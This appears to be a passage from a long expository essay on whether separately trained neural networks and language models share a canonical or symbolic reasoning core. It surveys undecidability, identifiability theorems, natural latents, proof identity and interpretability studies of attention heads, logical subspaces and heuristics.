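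The value $A=0.5$ is the same in both systems. With more dimensions, the entries of $A$ can change but its eigenvalues can't, so Schiffman compared cores from different training runs by their eigenvalues instead of their matrices.

The same kind of reduction turns both the early adder and the late adder into a network with one hidden neuron, whose value is $x_1+x_2$ up to a scale factor. They then have the same form, but only because the reduction removes the difference in when they add. Kalman's theorem also covers only linear systems, and language models have many nonlinear steps.

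### Two shortest formulas

Looking for the smallest description can also leave a tie. Suppose that three people vote yes or no, and we want a formula that is true unless they all vote the same way. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the formula must be true for every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ except 000 and 111. Let $x'$ mean "not $x$", let $xy$ mean "$x$ and $y$", and let + mean "or". Then both of these formulas work:

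$$x'y+y'z+z'x\qquad\text{and}\qquad xy'+yz'+zx'.$$

Each of the three products covers two of the six combinations:

| Votes $xyz$ | Product in the first formula | Product in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | $y'z$ | $zx'$ |
| 010 | $x'y$ | $yz'$ |
| 011 | $x'y$ | $zx'$ |
| 100 | $z'x$ | $xy'$ |
| 101 | $y'z$ | $xy'$ |
| 110 | $z'x$ | $yz'$ |

No shorter formula of this type exists. A single variable such as $x$ would be true at 111, and a single negated variable such as $x'$ would be true at 000, so every product needs at least two variables. Such a product covers at most two combinations, so covering all six takes at least three products.

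Swapping $x$ and $y$ turns one formula into the other, so any measure of simplicity that treats the variables alike must give both the same score. Two training runs could therefore find different simplest solutions, much as networks that learn modular addition end up with different frequencies.

The function still has a canonical form, because we can list the combinations that make it true. That list is unique and easy to compute, but it grows quickly. With 30 voters there are more than a billion combinations. The list also doesn't show how anyone works out the answer.

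### Programs in general

For programs in a general-purpose language, no method can compute a canonical form that depends only on what each program does. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

For any program P, we can write a program Q that receives a number $n$, runs P for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. We can also write a program Z that always outputs 0. Q and Z are equivalent exactly when P never stops. If we could compute canonical forms, we could compare those of Q and Z and learn whether P stops. For example, if P searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one, this comparison would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

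Using the shortest equivalent program as the canonical form has the same problem. Even for programs that only print a given text, no general method can find the shortest one. Suppose a program of 10,000 characters could find, for any text, the shortest program that prints it. With a few extra lines, it could go through all texts in order until it found one whose shortest program is longer than a million characters, and print that text. But the extended program would itself be little more than 10,000 characters long, which is a contradiction.

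The shortest program also depends on the programming language. If $K_1(x)$ and $K_2(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for a text $x$ in two languages, then

$$K_1(x)\le K_2(x)+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a program in language 1 that can run programs written in language 2. The constant is the same for every text, so it hardly matters for very long programs. For a compact reasoning core, however, it could be as large as the core itself. And the inequality limits only the difference in length. If one language has a built-in command for doubling and another has one for multiplying digits, the shortest multiplication programs in the two languages may use different algorithms.

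The *lambda calculus*, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, has a more limited kind of canonical form. Computing in it means simplifying an expression until no further step is possible, and the result is the expression's *normal form*. Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved that, whatever the order of the steps, an expression has at most one normal form, apart from the names of its variables. Some expressions have none. For example, the function $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ applies its input to itself. Applying it to a copy of itself gives an expression that simplifies only to itself, so the process never ends.

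These normal forms keep some differences between algorithms. In the lambda calculus, the number $n$ can stand for the instruction to do something $n$ times. There are then two ways to add $m$ and $n$:

$$\lambda m.\lambda n.\lambda f.\lambda x.\;m\,f\,(n\,f\,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda m.\lambda n.\lambda f.\lambda x.\;n\,f\,(m\,f\,x).$$

The expression on the left applies $f$ to $x$ first $n$ times and then $m$ times, and the one on the right does so in the opposite order. They give the same sum for any two numbers, but they are different expressions and both are already in normal form. A function can therefore have more than one normal form, even though each expression has at most one.

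Undecidability rules out only methods that must work for every program. The problem may be easy for a narrower class, as it is for finite automata. A language model with a limit on its input can receive only finitely many prompts, so in principle we could decide whether two models are equivalent by trying them all. In practice there are too many, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens. Ties for the simplest solution are probably a more serious problem for a bounded reasoner, since they can arise with only three variables.

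### What a model's predictions reveal about its last layer

Some uniqueness theorems apply directly to trained models. They concern *identifiability*, meaning that a model's outputs determine its internals up to some harmless change. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves such a theorem for a large family of networks that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

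Write $f(x)$ for the final hidden state on input $x$, and $g(y)$ for the output weights of token $y$. The token's score, or *logit*, is $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, and the model's probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ removes the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

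If two models give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one equation about the hidden state, and enough equations determine it.

For example, suppose a model has two numbers in its final hidden state and three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, with output weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the hidden state is (2, 1), the log of the probability ratio is 2 for *a* to *c* and 1 for *b* to *c*. Suppose a second model has output weights (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and gives the same probabilities as the first for every input. Its hidden state $(h_1,h_2)$ for this input must satisfy $h_1+h_2=2$ and $h_2=1$, so it must be (1, 1). For any input, subtracting the second number in the first model's hidden state from the first number gives the second model's hidden state, so one fixed matrix converts between the two.

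The theorem requires the two models to have final hidden states of the same width and to give exactly the same probabilities for every input. The output weights must also meet a *diversity condition*. For a hidden state of $M$ numbers, there must be $M$ differences between tokens' output weights that point in independent directions, which takes at least $M+1$ tokens. Language models usually have enough tokens; GPT-2 has about 50,000, and its hidden states have up to a few thousand numbers. Without this condition, the hidden state could contain anything in a direction that no output uses. For instance, the early adder's unused second neuron could compute any function of the inputs.

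Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a version of CCA that keeps only the main directions of variation. The final hidden states were more closely related across models than the hidden states at three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the final hidden state. But it doesn't confirm it, because the four models have different widths and give different probabilities.

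### Nearly the same predictions

Two real training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities, so it matters what happens when they come close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the guarantee can then fail completely. They measured closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

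averaged over inputs. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it is closely related to the loss that language models minimise in training.

Changes to very small probabilities barely affect the divergence. Suppose a model classifies a picture of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, "wolf" 0.000999 and "chair" 0.000001. Another model gives "cat" the same probability but swaps the other two. The divergence is only 0.007, even though the ratio of the "wolf" probability to the "chair" probability is 999 in the first model and 1/999 in the second. Those ratios determine the hidden states, so the hidden states can differ greatly.

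Nielsen and colleagues used this weakness to construct pairs of models. In each model, the output weights of the labels can be pictured as arrows of equal length, with the hidden state for each input close to the arrow of its correct label. The second model has the same arrows but assigns them to different labels, and its hidden states move with them. As the arrows grow longer, both models become almost certain of the right label, so their predictions approach each other even though the hidden states stay fixed. When the arrows' length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between the models never exceeded 0.001.

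Something similar happened in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers whose final hidden states had only two numbers, so the images of each label formed a cluster on a flat map. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, but between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. However, their predictions also differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1. Squeezing ten labels into two dimensions may also make such rearrangements more likely than in a language model. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar hidden states.

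A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the models' logits directly, after shifting each model's logits to average zero:

$$d^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' lists of logits. For the cat picture, this distance is about 9.8, although the divergence is only 0.007. They proved that if the distance is small enough, an approximately linear map must relate the final hidden states, provided that the logits vary in as many dimensions as the hidden state has.

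The divergence can limit this distance only if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and then the limit is very loose:

$$d^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of $D$ is about 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that $d^2$ is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues also found this difference when they trained student models to match a teacher's predictions. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher than students trained to minimise the divergence.

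So accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee the strong similarities that Murphy and Brostow found between the late layers of language models. These theorems also don't cover the earlier layers, where most of the steps towards an answer happen. Extending them to those layers is an open problem.

### Concepts that two agents can translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents that predict the world equally well must share a concept. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, or *latents*, but Alice's latents may differ from Bob's.

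A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas is a good example. If the gas has settled, we can find its temperature by measuring either of two distant regions. Once we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

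If Alice's latent is natural, Bob can work it out from his own latent, as long as his satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then capture everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, which includes Alice's latent because of redundancy. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so the two contain the same information, and a natural latent is unique up to a change of names.

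Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because the two observations are independent once either one is known. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob can always work out her latent only if it follows from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem tolerates small errors in the two conditions. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The majority in the first batch can almost always be inferred from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

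Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two yes-or-no sensors that agree nine times out of ten. Neither sensor determines any fact about the other with certainty, so only a constant latent satisfies redundancy. But a constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree, so it fails mediation.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions matters even more. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that transmits a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in $2^{50}$. The divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

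Commenters on the post doubted that this is a flaw. A short scientific paper can persuade someone to replace one theory of the brain with another, so a little evidence should sometimes change which concepts a person uses. The post also suggests a different construction that partly fixes the problem. The two agents still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel.

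Natural latents could help explain why different models represent some things, such as temperature or the colour of a bicycle, in similar ways. But they are variables in a description of the world, so they concern knowledge more than reasoning.

### The same conclusions, proofs or search

To define a canonical form for reasoning, we have to decide when two pieces of reasoning are equivalent. The loosest standard is that they reach the same conclusions from the same premises. For simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", a table showing whether the whole statement is true for each combination of true and false parts provides a canonical form. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that once statements can include "every" and "some", no method can decide in all cases whether two of them are logically equivalent, so these statements have no computable canonical form.

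A stricter standard compares proofs. In the 1970s the logician Dag Prawitz proposed that two proofs are the same if they become identical once we remove their detours. It is a detour, for example, to combine "Bo is a dax" and "Mip is a wug" into one statement and then extract "Bo is a dax" from it. Removing such detours gives a normal form, much as simplification does in the lambda calculus. In a suitable system every proof has exactly one normal form, and a computer can find it, though it may be far longer than the original proof.

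Under this standard, some proofs of the same claim still count as different. If two witnesses both say that a shop was open, we can conclude that it was by trusting either the first or the second. Neither argument contains a detour, and they would fail under different circumstances, so it seems right to count them as different.

Joachim Lambek suggested another standard, comparing proofs by how far each one generalises. Suppose the premises are $p$ and "if $p$ then $p$". We can apply the conditional once, twice or three times, and the conclusion is always $p$. A single application would also work with "if $p$ then $q$", giving the conclusion $q$. Two applications work only if $q$ is the same as $p$, because the result of the first is the starting point of the second. Three applications require the same thing. The proofs with two and three applications are therefore the same by Lambek's standard,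 but different by Prawitz's, because none of the applications is a detour. The two standards give different answers about whether two models share a proof, and neither is simply a mistake.

A proof also leaves out the *search* that found it. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and there are three options at each step. Someone who works forward from the premises may have to explore $3^{10}$ paths, or about 59,000. If there are also three options at each step backward from the conclusion, someone who works from both ends and meets in the middle may need only about $2\times3^5$, or 486. Both can find the same proof, but with time for only 1,000 paths, the second person will find it and the first probably won't. The search method affects which conclusions a reasoner with limited time reaches, and a canonical form for proofs would not capture this effect.

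Even the rules of valid inference are partly a matter of choice. *Classical logic*, which most mathematicians use, accepts "$p$ or not $p$" for every statement $p$. *Intuitionistic logic*, which grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's work, accepts it only when there is a proof of $p$ or a proof of not $p$.

A well-known example is the claim that there are irrational numbers $a$ and $b$ for which $a^b$ is rational. Let $q=\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$. If $q$ is rational, take $a=b=\sqrt2$. If it isn't, take $a=q$ and $b=\sqrt2$, because $q^{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,2}=2$. A classical reasoner accepts this argument, while an intuitionist objects that it doesn't show which pair works, although other arguments do.

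Whether proofs have canonical forms also depends on the logic. In a standard system for classical proofs, simplifying a proof by removing its detours can give different results depending on the order of removal. Yves Lafont showed that from any two classical proofs of a claim, one can build a third that simplifies to either. So if simplifying never changes a proof's identity, all classical proofs of a claim are the same proof. In intuitionistic logic, a claim can have different proofs even under that assumption.

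A defender of canonicity could reply that the two logics are closely related. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that, for statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", classical logic proves $p$ exactly when intuitionistic logic proves "not not $p$". Each side can therefore keep track of what the other accepts. But intuitionists don't regard "not not $p$" as the same claim as $p$, so the translation doesn't make the two ways of reasoning identical.

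The choice can arise even in simple problems, such as the example of the rain and the match. The person who lists every combination assumes that it is either raining or not. The person who supposes that it is raining and derives a contradiction doesn't need that assumption, so an intuitionist can accept the second argument as it stands. If separately trained models all preferred classical arguments, they could have learned the preference from their training text, since most mathematicians write that way.

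## Whether the shared part of reasoning is symbolic

A mechanism that many models share need not be symbolic, and people use "symbolic" in at least three senses. It can mean that a process applies rules to variables regardless of their values. It can mean that the process works the same way in any notation, so that "three plus five" and "3 + 5" lead to the same steps. Or it can mean that the process is a discrete program that someone could write down and run.

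A process can have one of these properties without the others. A child who has memorised the times tables gives the same answer to "seven times eight" and "7 × 8" without following a rule. A spreadsheet formula works for every number but fails on numbers written as words. A clock hand adds hours by the same rule from any starting time, although it moves continuously.

### Rules that ignore the values

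The most detailed evidence for rules over variables comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models patterns like those psychologists had used to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules. A prompt might contain the sequences "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". Both sequences follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be "ks". If they had followed ABB, it would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so a model can't rely on having seen them together before. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer 95 percent of the time.

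The proposed mechanism consists of three kinds of attention head. A head uses a *query* at one position to find matching *keys* at other positions, then copies in the *values* from those positions.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", the query matches the first "iac". But the head mainly copies where that token stands in the sequence, not which token it is. The result amounts to "same as the first item", or A, and it is the same for "ptest yi ptest".
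2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, continue the pattern. At the end of the prompt, they look back at the last item of each complete sequence, find A both times, and predict A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They look for the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished sequence and copy "ks".

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token has different roles. The sequences "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac" both end in "iac", but it is A in the first (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). They copied a head's output at that position from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. This should change nothing if the output encoded only the token, but if it encoded the role, the model should shift from the ABA answer, "ks", towards the ABB answer, "ixe". The model shifted this way for a small share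 of the heads.

The researchers confirmed by ablation that the model needs these heads. As they removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing other heads had the same effect only after almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

They then examined 12 more models. All nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. So several separately trained families share a mechanism at this level of description.

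The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular tokens. However, a classifier trained on these outputs to tell ABA from ABB was more than 98 percent accurate on completely different tokens, so part of each output represents the rule independently of the tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover information might explain *content effects*, in which people and language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the problems have the same logical form.

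One set of heads also probably does not serve every task. The three stages appeared again in analogies between letter strings and between words, such as pairs of opposites. The heads that mattered for letter strings largely matched those for ABA patterns, but for word analogies the match was weak or negative. A model may therefore use the same strategy with different heads for different tasks, rather than the single core that the strong hypothesis requires.

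### The same variables, applied by a different method

In a follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that models can form such variables and then apply them differently. They trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Abstraction heads appeared in the first layer, but induction and retrieval heads did not. Instead, the models kept the two tokens of the unfinished pattern in separate parts of the hidden state and rotated that state when the rule required it.

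Suppose the hidden state is (3, 5), where 3 stands for the A token and 5 for the B token, and the output is always the second number. Under ABB the state can stay as it is, and the output is 5. Under ABA a quarter turn changes the state to (−5, 3), and the output is 3. This follows the same rule as the three-stage mechanism but takes different steps. The task may explain the difference, since these models saw only one complete sequence before the unfinished one and had no earlier examples to combine.

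Li and Webb also asked when models learn the variables at all. They averaged the hidden state at the third token over many ABA prompts to get $\hat e_A$, and over ABB prompts to get $\hat e_B$. In an ABA prompt, they then replaced the hidden state $z$ at that position with

$$z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B,$$

and made the opposite change in ABB prompts. The *flip rate* is how often the model switched to the answer that the other rule would give.

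| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | About 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Every token can be A or B | 98% |
| Every token is always A or always B | About 0% |

The models in the last row answered nearly all ordinary test questions correctly because they could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs. Such models with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed these roles at test time. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a symbolic rule.

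The network's design mattered much less. Transformers without some of the features that seem useful for symbols had flip rates of 90 to 100 percent, and simple networks without attention developed similar variables. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a model with only two layers can learn an abstract template. So varied data may lead quite different networks to develop variables without making them share the rest of the algorithm. However, Taylor Webb worked on both the original study and the follow-up, so the follow-up is not an independent check.

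### Judging arguments about invented things

Completing ABA patterns falls far short of logic. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) asked models whether short arguments were valid. For example, "If Bo is a dax, Bo is heavy. Bo is a dax. Therefore, Bo is heavy" is valid. Swapping the second premise and the conclusion makes the argument invalid, because Bo could be heavy for another reason.

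They looked for the smallest part of the hidden state that a model needs for this task. If $\mu$ is an average hidden state on ordinary text and the columns of $U$ are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, the method replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$\mu+UU^{\top}(h-\mu).$$

This keeps only the variation along those directions. The researchers adjusted $U$ to make the model's predictions match the original ones as closely as possible.

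When the researchers kept only two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or one direction at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, the models still judged 96 to 99 percent of arguments correctly on average. Removing only these directions reduced accuracy to 50 or 51 percent, about the level of guessing. Both results also held for arguments with invented words. Removing the directions barely affected factual recall, memory for words or multiplication, while keeping only the directions ruined performance on these tasks.

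This supports a partial separation of logic from knowledge, but a single direction is unlikely to contain the rules of logic. It provides only one number per token, which is enough to record a verdict such as "valid". These are also roughly the layers where a linear probe can first recover whether an argument is valid, so earlier layers may have done most of the reasoning. The subspace may mainly carry the result forward, as Schiffman's single direction for grammatical number may do.

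The models had to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so Kean and Boix-Adsera checked whether the subspace merely selected a digit. It seemed to do so in the last layer they tested in Qwen, where removing it ruined performance on factual questions when the answers were labelled 1 and 2 but not when they were labelled A and B. In the middle layers, removing it did not ruin performance with either set of labels, so the subspace there does more than select a digit. But keeping only the subspace and removing it both affected deductions over several steps, which suggests that such deductions need more than the subspace.

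The two models' subspaces also looked different. When the researchers plotted two directions for each model, the arguments in Qwen separated by validity, while those in Gemma clustered by logical form. The models may therefore share the ability to judge an argument but organise that judgement differently.

### The same reasoning in another notation

A model could follow one set of rules over variables in English and a separate set in computer code. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) tested whether models represent the same reasoning alike in different notations. They wrote three examples of each of 18 concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor or combining directions on a map. Each example appeared in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, which made 324 texts. They gave these to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

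In the full hidden states, the distance between two texts was related much more to their notation than to their concept. Yuan and Su correlated these distances with whether the texts shared a concept or a notation. Across the five models, the highest correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 for concept and from 0.43 to 0.53 for notation.

They then averaged each concept's hidden states over all notations and examples, and kept the ten directions in which the 18 averages differed most. Within this subspace, the grouping by concept became two to three times stronger and the grouping by notation almost disappeared. The averaging explains part of this. If each hidden state were simply a concept part plus a notation part, every average would contain the same mixture of notations, so the averages would differ only by concept. Results for concepts not used to choose the directions are more informative,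 and Yuan and Su report that the subspace generalises to them.

To test whether the ten-dimensional subspace affects behaviour, the researchers ran the model on a text in one notation but replaced the part of its hidden state in that subspace with the same part for the same concept in another notation. This preserved 90 to 96 percent of the model's output, compared with 44 to 56 percent when they replaced the whole hidden state. Removing the part in the subspace disrupted the output, which suggests that the model uses it and that the output wasn't preserved merely because the replacement changed directions the model hardly uses.

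Whole hidden states moved more easily between English and mathematics than between English and Python. The model's ten most likely next tokens overlapped by 65 to 73 percent for English and mathematics, but by only 16 to 22 percent for English and Python. Yuan and Su suggest that prose and mathematics describe what is true, while code describes what to do. But this doesn't explain why English and Chinese, both prose, overlapped by only 27 to 50 percent. The overlap may depend partly on which tokens normally come next in each notation.

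Yuan and Su also compared the subspaces of different models and report CCA correlations above 0.79 for every pair. The strength of this evidence depends on how many items they compared. Subtracting the overall mean from 18 concept averages leaves 17 dimensions. Two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of a 17-dimensional space have an average squared correlation of 10/17, so a typical correlation would be about 0.77. With all 324 texts, the same calculation gives about 0.18. A correlation of 0.79 would therefore be barely above chance if they compared the concept averages, but strong evidence of similarity if they compared all the texts.

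Even a real match would not show that the models share rules. A text about greatest common divisors has the same topic in every notation, and a model could recognise that topic without being able to calculate a divisor. Each text also states its conclusion, so the model does not have to work it out.

*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) is open to the same doubt. They paired proofs in English with the same proofs in logical symbols, and used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find a subspace of 32 directions in which a model's hidden states for the two versions varied together. They then amplified the part of the hidden states that lay in this subspace while the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11 points across five models and four tests. In a comparison on one model, random directions brought no consistent gain.

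But both versions of a proof mention the same things. "Tweety is a bird" becomes "bird(tweety)", so the CCA could match the two by topic. Fang and colleagues found that names and concepts such as "Tweety" and "bird" had the largest share of their hidden states in the subspace, while words such as "not" and "every" had smaller shares. However, directions found with one set of artificial proofs also raised accuracy on exam-style logic questions by 2.6 to 4.4 points, which topic matching would not easily explain.

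The push may also have improved the writing more than the logic. In Llama 3.1 8B, written solutions that were wrong without the push became almost ten steps shorter on average, and the model got stuck in repetitive loops less often. The test counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't reach it within 1,024 tokens, so finishing sooner could by itself raise the score. Fang and colleagues fitted a separate subspace for each model and test, so their results don't show whether different models share one.

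### The same deduction about another subject

To separate rules from topics, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept each deduction fixed and changed its subject. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, they had GPT-5 write 30 deductions of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in four languages. As a model read each text, they recorded its average hidden state for each step. These averages formed a path through the model's hidden space.

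They compared these paths by *position* (where each point lies), *velocity* (the change from one point to the next) and *curvature* (how sharply the path bends). For three consecutive points, the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through them.

For example, one path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), and another from (5, 5) to (6, 5) to (6, 6). Their positions differ, but both have velocities (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a curvature of about 1.41. Rotating the second path would change its velocities but not its curvature. Similarly, the subject of a text might determine where its path lies, and the deduction might determine the path's shape.

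These are the average similarities in Qwen3 0.6B between texts that share a deduction, a topic or a language:

| Measure | Same deduction | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature with the steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The positions depended mostly on language, while curvature was most similar between texts with the same deduction. Five other models from the Qwen and Llama families showed the same pattern. The similarity in curvature is better evidence of sensitivity to form than a match between notations, because the texts have different subjects.

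But texts that share a deduction may also share wording and sentence length. If GPT-5 wrote the fourth step of every version as a short sentence beginning with "therefore", the paths could bend alike at that point because of the wording. Shuffling the steps destroys both the logic and these patterns, so it can't show which of them made the paths similar. A stricter test would keep the wording and sentence lengths but make one step invalid.

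The models also read only finished deductions, and the researchers say they can't relate the paths to answer accuracy. They compared paths only within each model, so the results don't show that a path in Qwen has the same shape as the corresponding path in Llama.

### From a network to a program

In the most demanding sense, a network's reasoning is symbolic if a program can replace the network. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and tried to convert each network into Python code automatically. Their method produced correct programs for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed when asked to write the programs itself. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62.

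The method first uses the freedom to change a network's coordinates to put its hidden states into a simpler standard form. For example, a network that tracks whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s might have a hidden state close to 1.3 for even and −0.4 for odd. We can relabel these values as 0 and 1 and record what happens after each input:

| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
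| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A search through short formulas then finds that the next state is 1 exactly when the current state and the input differ, a rule that fits in one line of Python. Every correct automaton for the task reduces to this two-state machine.

The approach requires hidden states to cluster around a manageable number of separate points. A hidden state in a large language model has thousands of numbers and reflects many things at once, so a complete table would be impossibly long. There is also no general method for finding a canonical program.

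A correct program may also leave out how the network works. A network that adds by rotation could yield the line "return (a + b) % 53", which is accurate but omits the circles and frequencies. A short program for the ABA task could check which earlier item matches the third and return the item in the same place in the unfinished sequence. The same program would describe both Llama's three kinds of attention head and Li and Webb's rotation.

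One way to test such a program is to compare its mistakes with the network's. Llama 3.1 70B gets the ABA task wrong 5 percent of the time, so a program that always gets it right must leave out something the network does.

### Cutting a written solution to its core

A language model's written reasoning looks a little like a program, so it is a natural place to look for a symbolic core. Researchers took written solutions to six sets of problems in arithmetic, mathematics, science and common sense, and removed steps as long as the model's answer stayed the same. On average they removed 46 percent of the steps, and the shortened solutions preserved the original answer in 86 percent of cases. When they gave the shortened solutions to models from other families, those models gave the same answer 85 percent of the time.

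This shows that different models can use the same short text, but not that they would have found the steps themselves or that they process them alike. If one of the remaining steps is "so she has 17 apples left", almost any model can give the answer without following the argument.

A solution may also have more than one core. Suppose it states an essential result twice. We can delete either statement but not both, so the order of deletion determines which one survives. As with the two shortest formulas for the three voters, making the text as short as possible doesn't guarantee a unique result.

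### Many partial rules

A rival view is that models reason with many rules that each work some of the time, rather than with one compact program. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued this about arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). In several language models, they found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. Combinations of these neurons, which they called a "bag of heuristics", explained most of the models' accuracy.

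For example, when a model adds 47 + 36, one neuron might make answers between 80 and 89 more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 3. Neither neuron computes the sum alone, but 83 is the only answer that both make more likely.

Networks that do modular addition, such as adding hours on a clock, combine their frequencies in a similar way, but McCracken and colleagues regard that method as a single algorithm. So a collection of partial cues can be described compactly if one rule explains which cues the network learns and how it combines them.

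Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed such a description for ordinary addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three language models represent numbers on a helix and seem to add by combining the rotations for the two numbers, much like the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues had studied two of these models, so the same network can look like a bag of heuristics when researchers examine one neuron at a time and like an algorithm when they examine the neurons together.

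This reply works better for arithmetic than for reasoning in general, because addition has a regular structure that a helix can match. Nobody has found a comparable description of how a model decides which premise to use next or when to try a proof by contradiction.

Li and Webb's results suggest that heuristics and rules can also be stages of learning. Models with a small vocabulary first solved the ABA task using simple token statistics, and developed variables only after much longer training. Large language models are trained on extremely varied text, which should favour variables for common patterns. But their training data may include some kinds of problem in only a few forms, so models could keep using heuristics for those problems.

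The two views are also compatible. A model could have separate symbolic rules for repeating patterns, choosing names and judging conditionals, but no general program for reasoning. Researchers could test this by counting the components a model needs as they add new kinds of problem. The count should level off if the model has a general program and keep growing if it has separate rules.
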